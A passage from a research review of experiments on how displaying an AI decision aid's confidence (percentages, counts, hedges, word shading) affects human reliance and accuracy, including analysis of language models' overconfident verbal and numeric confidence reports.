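The displays may have helped people rely on the aid at the right times. Reliance rose by 1.05 points between the lowest and highest confidence with a display and by 0.75 without one. The correlation between reliance and the aid's actual reliability was also weakest in the group without a display, at 0.21, compared with 0.28 to 0.32 in the others. Price found no significant difference between these correlations, but with 20 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit.

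Price suggests that designers may be wasting their effort when they add a confidence display to an aid like this. That is reasonable for an aid whose suggestions people can check in half a minute. But a radar operator can't look up whether a contact is hostile, and the pilots in McGuirl and Sarter's icing simulator couldn't look up the state of the tail. Price's study doesn't show whether the format matters when users have to judge advice they can't verify.

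### People follow the confidence, and accuracy stays the same

*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) used a task in which checking was impossible. 72 people read descriptions of Americans from the 1994 census and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year, then chose between their own prediction and an AI's. Half of the participants saw the AI's confidence, shown as the number of times out of 10 that it was right about similar people. All participants earned five cents for each correct final answer and lost two cents for each wrong one.

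People who saw the AI's confidence chose its prediction much more often when that confidence was above 80%, while people who didn't see it relied on the AI about equally at every confidence level. The pattern held even for participants who had to decide whether to hand a case over to the AI without seeing its prediction.

Yet final accuracy didn't improve. Zhang and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people and the AI found the same cases hard. People were right 65% of the time, against 75% for the AI, and were less accurate than the AI at every level of confidence. They mostly agreed with the AI already when it was very confident, and their own guesses were no better than the AI's when it wasn't.

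This is the complementary-knowledge explanation, and the opening example shows how it works. The aid is right in only 8 of the 20 cases that the person sets aside. The total number of correct decisions is 72 plus however many of those 20 the person gets right. Someone who gets 60% of them right reaches 84. Someone who gets 40% right, as the aid does, reaches 80, the same as by always following the aid. At 30% the total falls to 78, even though the person has identified the weakest recommendations perfectly.

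Zhang and colleagues tried to test the explanation by training a second AI without information about marital status and telling some participants that they had this fact and the AI didn't. This made no significant difference to reliance or to the benefit of showing confidence. But leaving out marital status only lowered the AI's accuracy in testing from 84% to 83%. Knowing it could hardly have helped people much either, so the explanation still needs a proper test.

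People may also believe a confidence figure without acting on it. *When Confidence Meets Accuracy* (Rechkemmer and Yin, 2022) found that before people had seen how well a machine-learning model performed, its stated confidence affected how far they believed its predictions (effect size 0.111), but had no significant effect on how often they agreed with it or switched to its answer (0.005 or less for each). Once people had seen the model at work, its observed accuracy affected acceptance more than its stated confidence did, according to a later summary in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026).

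### A percentage or a count?

The clearest sign that format can affect reliance comes from skin cancer screening. In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) asked 50 people without medical training to judge whether 15 skin lesions were cancerous, before and after seeing an AI's opinion. The AI was right about 12 of them. One group saw no confidence figure, another saw the AI's raw confidence as a percentage, a third saw a percentage corrected to match the AI's real accuracy, and a fourth saw the corrected figure as a count.

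Cao and colleagues looked at cases where people initially disagreed with the AI. When the AI's confidence was shown as a count, people were more likely to switch to its answer if its confidence was higher. When it was shown as either percentage, the level of confidence made no detectable difference to whether they switched.

The count was an odd one, though. For a lesion that the AI considered 72% likely to be benign, the display said that out of 100 similar cases the AI would call 72 benign, and that 51 of those 72 really would be. If the 100 cases were truly similar, the AI should call nearly all of them benign and be right about 72. The designers had in effect multiplied the confidence by itself:

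number shown as actually benign = 100 × confidence × confidence

Squaring exaggerates differences, so when confidence rises from 60% to 90%, this number rises from 36 to 81. People may have responded to the count because it made low confidence look much worse, and a plain "72 out of 100" might have worked less well. The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks, since the test seems to treat about 100 decisions by about a dozen people as if each came from a different person.

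The count didn't prevent people from accepting bad advice either. When people first disagreed with the AI and the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer in 44% of cases with no confidence display, 50% with the raw percentage, 61% with the corrected percentage and 57% with the count. The differences weren't significant.

This may be because the AI's raw confidence in its three mistakes was 94%, 82% and 64%, so someone who used the display exactly as intended would still have accepted at least two of them. People could have corrected some of these mistakes, since on their own they were right about those three lesions 57% of the time, compared with 53% for all 15. If they had kept their own answers on those three and followed the AI on the rest, they would have averaged 91%. Instead they averaged 67%, well below the AI's 80%. Complementary knowledge is therefore not enough by itself. The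 aid also has to be less confident where it is wrong, or its display can't show people which cases they would judge better themselves.

### Marking words, steps or whole answers

Designers also have to decide which part of a language model's answer to attach the uncertainty to. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an AI's answer. Half the answers were wrong. One group saw a bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer. Another saw a diagram that split the answer into a claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. A third saw individual words shaded red, darker where the model was less certain, and the rest saw no uncertainty. Everyone could follow links or search the web.

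The d′ values below are rough calculations from the average agreement rates.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when AI was right | Agreed when AI was wrong | d′ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 0.90 | 66% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 0.60 | 62% |
| Steps in the argument | 82% | 52% | 0.87 | 65% |
| Single words | 89% | 57% | 1.02 | 65% |

Shading doubtful words made people more willing to accept the AI's answers, with little sign that they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Agreement rose by about 6 percentage points when the AI was right and by about the same when it was wrong. Half the answers were wrong, so the gain and loss in accuracy cancelled out. If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, the shading would raise accuracy by nearly 5 points, because most of the extra answers they accepted would be right.

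The increase in agreement is surprising, because the marks point out doubts. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the marks reassure people locally, and readers may well assume that unshaded words have been checked. The shading also reflects the probability the model gave each word, which can be low because another word would mean the same thing, or high even though the statement is false. Some participants found the marks useful for deciding what to check, while others called them visual noise.

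People who saw the diagram followed links about 43% less often and searched the web about 28% less often than people with no uncertainty display, but they were no more likely to agree with the AI. They seem to have examined the diagram instead of outside sources. That would save time if the diagram's percentages were trustworthy, but they came from the same model that wrote the answer.

The differences in accuracy and in how strongly agreement depended on whether the AI was right weren't significant, so the low d′ for whole answers may be due to chance. Each version also had its own graphic and its own way of estimating uncertainty, so the level of detail may not have caused the differences in behaviour. Villavicencio and colleagues cite a 2023 comparison of graphics by Zhao and colleagues, *Evaluating the impact of uncertainty visualization on model reliance*. It found that ordinal graphics,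 which show uncertainty in ordered levels, can better match people's use of a model to its uncertainty.

### Doubt in the right place

Kim and colleagues placed their hedges at random, and the hedges hardly changed how well people spotted errors. Poelitz and colleagues tested hedges that weren't random. They used recordings of a puzzle in which a human described a piece and an AI chose one and placed it. The human couldn't see the AI's board, and the AI had chosen correctly only about 36% of the time. The study had 210 people take the human's role and say whether they would accept each move, undo it or ask for more information.

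One group read the AI's original messages. Three others also got a precise description of the piece the AI had placed, and two of these groups saw hedges on some moves. One of the two saw hedges that the researchers had put on about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. The other saw a hedge whenever the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty was high. A fifth group read the original messages but could see the board. The last column is calculated from the acceptance rates, counting a decision as sound if the person accepted a right move or didn't accept a wrong one.

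| What people saw | Accepted right moves | Accepted wrong moves | Sound decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% | 42% |
| Description added | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| Description, hedges on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| Description, hedges from the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |
| Original message and the board | 65% | 30% | 68% |

Hedges on wrong moves worked about as well as letting people see the board. But a real aid couldn't place hedges this accurately, because if it could detect its wrong moves, it wouldn't recommend them. Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty showed no sign of a benefit. They reduced acceptance of right moves more than of wrong ones, though neither reduction was statistically significant compared with the description alone.

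The wording was the same in both groups, so the placement of the hedges must explain the difference. Of the moves marked for a hedge based on the AI's own uncertainty, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves, so hedges placed at random would have done almost as well. People were in effect getting random hedges again, and better phrasing or graphics could not have fixed that.

Accepting a move had no consequences for people in this study, and they might behave differently in a live puzzle. Still, the description alone prevented many errors without any expression of confidence, by giving people a fact they could compare with what they had asked for.

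### Can people read the display but not use it?

The format often makes little difference to decisions. This may be because people can read most formats well enough, or because they don't know enough independently of the aid to benefit from what they read.

The legibility explanation fits Price's second study, in which reliance rose with confidence under all four displays, but it fits Cao and colleagues' results less well. Hardly anyone misreads "72", so the people who saw percentages must have failed later, when using the number to decide. The gain from integrated displays in the Toronto combat experiments also suggests that people can act more readily on one legible format than on another.

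Small errors in reading the aid's confidence would be hard to detect in people's decisions. Suppose the person in the opening example uses a slightly worse format, and one in five of the cases they set aside is the wrong one. Of the 20 cases set aside, the aid is then right 40% of the time in 16 and 90% of the time in the other 4. The person gives up 6.4 + 3.6 = 10 correct recommendations instead of 8, and the total falls from 84 to 82. For a 2-point difference to be twice its standard error, a study would need about 2,800 independent decisions with each format. Price had fewer than 750 for each display in the block with accurate confidence. So "no difference between formats" often means no difference large enough for a small study to detect.

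*How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance* (Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers, 2023) did include enough decisions to detect small effects. In the experiment, 135 people each sorted 192 blurry images into 16 categories, such as bear or bicycle, with help from one of three image classifiers. Some saw only the classifier's best guess, while others saw its confidence in every category as a shade of green.

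With the best classifier, which was more accurate than people, showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final answer by 14%, enough to take someone from 80% correct to about 82%. People who saw its confidence also changed their answers less often, so they gained by being more selective. With a classifier about as accurate as people, showing confidence had no significant effect on accuracy. With the worst classifier, showing confidence lowered the odds by 23%, perhaps because that classifier's confidence was the worst calibrated.

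A display can therefore help people choose when to follow the aid, though not by much. But part of the benefit may have come from seeing the classifier's second and third choices, which were visible because the shades of green covered every category. Someone torn between a cat and a dog could use those shades even if the classifier's best guess was a bear. A single percentage or pie slice doesn't show these alternatives.

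The knowledge explanation better accounts for why showing confidence can help no more than showing none. Zhang and colleagues' participants used the confidence sensibly but gained nothing, because they were worse than the AI even where its confidence was lowest. Villavicencio and colleagues' participants could search the web, but the questions were so hard that one participant who reported checking carefully and feeling very confident got only half of them right. In the Army's 1985 air defence experiment, by contrast, people did have something to add, because they had a cue that the computer lacked.

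It also predicts when the format should matter. People who can't beat the aid even on its weakest recommendations do best to follow it every time, and then a pie, a mesh and a number will all produce the same decisions. Only people with useful knowledge of their own have a reason to treat low and high confidence differently, so only they can make worse decisions by misreading the display. Experiments on untrained volunteers may therefore underestimate how much the format matters to experienced operators.

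Designers can sometimes supply the missing knowledge. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, 2026) let non-experts inspect the evidence behind an AI's verdict on a factual claim. People used the evidence to check the AI both when it was certain and when it was uncertain, though less often when it also explained its verdict in plain language. They went back to the evidence when the explanation seemed flawed or incomplete. A combat identification aid could show which radar cue its answer depends on, if the operator has time to look.

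A direct test of the two explanations would vary both the format and the person's knowledge. Half the participants could get a cue that the aid lacks, as in the 1985 experiment. The cue would have to be far more informative than marital status was for the income model. If the format affected accuracy only for those participants, lack of knowledge would explain the earlier null results. If the format made no difference even to them, in a study with several thousand decisions for each format, designers could use any legible format.

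## What happens when the displayed confidence is wrong?

An operator can read a display perfectly, know something the aid doesn't, and still decide badly because the displayed confidence is wrong. Suppose an aid is right only 65% of the time when it displays 90%. It labels a contact "hostile", and the operator is 70% sure that the contact is friendly. The operator combines the odds correctly:

(0.3/0.7) × (0.9/0.1) = 3.86, which is a 79% chance that the contact is hostile.

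With the aid's real accuracy, the result would be:

(0.3/0.7) × (0.65/0.35) = 0.80, which is a 44% chance.

The operator follows the aid when they should overrule it. In 100 such cases, they expect to treat 21 friendly contacts as hostile but actually treat 56 that way.

The table repeats the calculation for operators who are more or less sure, under the same assumptions as in the earlier examples.

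| Operator's confidence in "friendly" | Chance of hostile, as calculated from the display | Real chance of hostile | Extra mistakes per 100 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 86% | 55% | 0 |
| 70% | 79% | 44% | 11 |
| 80% | 69% | 32% | 37 |
| 95% | 32% | 9% | 0 |

Suppose an aid displays 90% confidence when its answer has only a 65% chance of being right. The error changes the decision only for operators who are between 65% and 90% sure of a different answer. They should overrule the aid, but the display leads them to follow it. An operator who is 60% sure should follow the aid anyway, and one who is 95% sure will overrule it anyway.

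Underconfidence can be worse. If the aid displays 65% when it is right 90% of the time, an operator who is 70% sure will wrongly overrule it and make 59 extra mistakes in 100. People can misjudge their own confidence too. *Are You Really Sure?* (2024) found that when neither the person's confidence nor the AI's matched how often they were right, the person very rarely reached the right final decision.

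### Logic puzzles with misleading labels

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested misleading confidence on 184 people. Each person answered 20 logic puzzles, then saw a simulated AI's answer labelled high, medium or low confidence and could change their own. The AI was right on 10 of the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone had been right about 26% of the time, so most participants had a lot to gain from good advice.

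The AI's confidence matched its answer on eight puzzles, where it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. People's accuracy on these puzzles rose by 20 percentage points after they saw the advice. On seven puzzles the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence, and accuracy rose by only 2 points, which could be chance. The AI showed medium confidence on the other five.

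Overconfidence led people to give up correct answers, while underconfidence led them to keep wrong ones. When the AI was wrong, people who had started with the correct answer gave it up about a third of the time if the AI showed high confidence, but only about one time in eight if it showed low confidence. When the AI was right, people who had started with a wrong answer switched about one time in seven if the AI showed low confidence, compared with about two-thirds of the time if it showed high confidence.

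Fregosi and colleagues call the first set of puzzles calibrated and the second miscalibrated. But even a calibrated aid should be wrong in 10 of every 100 cases where it displays 90% confidence, whereas the labels in the first set always pointed the right way and those in the second always pointed the wrong way. The 18-point difference is therefore probably larger than the gain from correcting a real aid's confidence. Difficulty or practice may also explain part of the difference, because the two sets contained different puzzles and everyone saw them in the same order.

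A more ordinary correction had no visible benefit in the skin cancer study by Cao and colleagues, but it only reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 11 percentage points to 6 on a test set of 50 images.

Across the 15 puzzles, someone who took "high" confidence to mean the AI was right and "low" to mean it was wrong would have been correct 8 times, about as often as by guessing. People still followed the labels, and they rated the advice as more useful when the AI showed high confidence (2.48 on a four-point scale) than when it showed low confidence (1.87). Matching the confidence to whether the answer was right raised the rating only from 2.09 to 2.21.

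### Do people notice, and does a warning help?

Two online experiments, first released in 2024, tested a milder and more realistic fault. In each, 126 people decided whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, before and after seeing an AI's answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. The display showed this confidence as a percentage with a pointer on a colour scale.

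People in the first experiment got no feedback. They had trouble detecting that the AI's displayed confidence was wrong and tended to assume it was accurate. Those with the overconfident AI accepted more wrong advice, and those with the underconfident AI rejected more correct advice. Both groups gained less from the AI than people with the calibrated version.

Participants were unlikely to notice that the displayed confidence was wrong. They had ten practice photos and could compare the AI's answers only with their own, which were right about 65% of the time. Even with feedback, an observer would need about 84 cases before a gap of 10 percentage points was twice its standard error, and about 15 cases for a fall from 90% to 65% to meet the same standard.

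In the second experiment, the researchers told people whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and gave them feedback during practice. Most could then recognise when its confidence was wrong.

| What people learned about the AI | Average displayed confidence | How often people adopted its answer | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underconfident | 60% | 45% | 7.0 points |
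| Well calibrated | 70% | 59% | 12.5 points |
| Overconfident | 80% | 46% | 8.0 points |

None of these gains differed significantly from those in the first experiment. The warning about overconfidence made people accept less wrong advice, but it also made them reject more correct advice, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. The warning about underconfidence should have made people rely on the AI more, but it had no significant effect on their reliance. (The published rates of rejecting correct advice and adopting advice in general can't share the same base, so only the differences between groups are informative.)

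People who learned that the confidence was wrong also lost trust in the AI's answers, although the answers were as accurate as in the calibrated group. The warning's wording may have contributed. Its example of overconfidence was an AI that claims 90% and is right 70% of the time, a gap twice as large as the real one, so anyone who applied the example literally would have corrected too much. This explanation is untested, but it suggests that a designer who knows the size of the error should correct the number instead of adding a warning.

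People can learn to correct for wrong confidence scores themselves if they get enough feedback. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, had 200 people judge 50 times whether an AI was right about which colour of dots was more common, with feedback after every judgment. The numbers of dots were equal, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. With an overconfident AI, accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten, about the same as with ordinary or underconfident scores. When the scale was reversed, so that high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, people reached only 69%, and 44% never learned the pattern.

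These were unusually good conditions for learning. The AI's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly, so someone who knew the pattern could have been right 97% of the time. People can adjust for a consistent error of this kind, but no adjustment helps if the confidence is equally high for right and wrong answers.

Exaggerated confidence can improve decisions. Stanford HAI's *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance* describes a 2022 study in which people did better on either/or questions when the researchers inflated the AI's confidence. This may be because people usually give an aid's evidence too little weight. If someone gives it half the proper weight, measured in log odds, an accurate 70% affects them as 60% should, and the aid would have to display about 84% to have the effect that 70% should have. But 84% would mislead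 a colleague who takes the number at face value, so inflating the confidence shown to a whole crew is risky.

### Asking a language model for a number

A target identifier calculates its confidence from its data, but a designer may get a language model's confidence by asking the model for it. The form of the question can then change the confidence the model reports.

In August 2026, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi tested this in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* on Qwen3-4B, a small language model, with its step-by-step reasoning turned off. They used 450 short stories about a hidden object. In one, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box, and it isn't in the white one. The story doesn't settle whether the pencil is in the blue box, so the model should express uncertainty when asked. In 150 of the stories, the clues did settle the question.

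The model expressed its certainty in three ways. In the verbal setting, it completed a sentence about where the object was, for example with "is" or "might be". In the abstention setting, it could answer "I don't know". In the numeric setting, it rated its confidence from 1 to 5, and anything below 5 counted as uncertain.

| Setting | Wrongly certain, out of the 300 uncertain stories |
|---|---|
| Verbal | 14% |
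| Abstention | 27% |
| Numeric | 80% |

The numeric result is striking because even a 4 would have counted as a correct expression of doubt. But the three prompts set slightly different tasks. The abstention prompt included instructions for when the answer couldn't be determined, while the numeric prompt required the model to rate its confidence in the answer to a yes-or-no question without giving the answer. A 5 might in principle express certainty that the question has no definite answer.

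A further test suggests that the model's numeric confidence did not reflect its internal uncertainty. Mazzaccara and colleagues identified 20 internal features that made the model express uncertainty, then strengthened them in cases where it had been wrongly certain. This corrected 32 of 34 verbal errors and 30 of 82 abstention errors, but only 1 of 241 numeric errors. The model almost always answered 5, regardless of its internal state.

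Other studies of small models report similar results. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence percentages more than 90% of the time, even though their internal states contained useful information about whether they were right. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), models correctly answered 16% to 29% of the questions on a hard test with ten choices per question, but their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy.

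Larger models and step-by-step reasoning reduce overconfidence, according to research that Mazzaccara and colleagues cite, so the 80% figure shouldn't be applied to the best current systems. But large models could still be overconfident in 2025. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a drawing-recognition game in which Google's Gemini predicted that it would get about 10 of 20 drawings right. It got fewer than one right on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got about 14.

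Training can bring a model's displayed confidence closer to its accuracy on average, but make it worse at showing users which answers to check. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that rewarding models for calibration cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from about 25 percentage points to 8–14. But the chance that a correct answer had higher confidence than a wrong one fell from 71–74% to 64–68%.

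An interface can still display numbers, because how a designer obtains the confidence is separate from how the interface displays it. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) trained a separate model to predict confidence as a number, and its figures matched the language model's actual uncertainty at least as well as trained verbal hedges did. A designer could also let the model write "might be", check how often such answers have been right, and display that percentage. It is unsafe to ask the model for a percentage and display its reply unchecked.

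### Does a precise number lend authority to a bad estimate?

There is some evidence that precise numbers are more persuasive. Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* describes experiments in which people took exact figures, such as 20.85 miles instead of 21, as a sign that the source was confident. But those figures were answers to questions, not statements of confidence, so "87.3% sure" might not have the same effect. In the large experiment by Warren and colleagues, people gave percentages the lowest trust ratings.

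*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that numbers from machines can imply precision they don't have. This concern is reasonable, but the paper does not test it. Microsoft similarly advises designers to match the precision of a displayed number to the precision of the system. That would rule out displaying 87.3% for most aids, but rounding to 90% would not correct the overestimate if the aid is really right 65% of the time.

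Fregosi and colleagues' results suggest that a vaguer display would not protect the operator. The AI in their study never displayed a number, but a plain "high" was enough to make people abandon correct answers. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people also rely too much on confidently worded answers. In *From Delays to Densities* (2024), vaguer wording or graphics had little effect on people's decisions, though hedging had some effect on their trust.

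A wrong estimate can also mislead the operator when it is put into words. If the aid turned its false 90% into "highly likely hostile", at least nine in ten of the people in Kucharski's quiz would take that to mean 75% or more. An operator who read it this way and was 70% sure that the contact was friendly would still follow the aid. A vague word could protect the operator only if it sounded less certain than the aid's estimate, but it would then also weaken the aid's advice when the estimate was right.

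These experiments show that wrong confidence can mislead people whether it is shown as a percentage or a label. They don't show which format does more harm, because none of them gave people the same wrong estimates in both forms. There is also little evidence on how an error affects people's trust. Warren and colleagues' interviewees expected to be angry if a highly confident answer turned out wrong, and merely confused if a low-confidence answer turned out right, but there were only eight of them and they were imagining the situation.

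A designer with records of past cases can be precise without overstating the evidence. If the aid has displayed 90% in 40 cases and been right in 26, the screen could show "right in 26 of 40 similar cases". This corrects the confidence level to 65% and shows that it is based on only 40 cases, which gives a standard error of about 8 percentage points. Whether a hurried operator would treat 26 of 40 more cautiously than 650 of 1,000 still needs testing.
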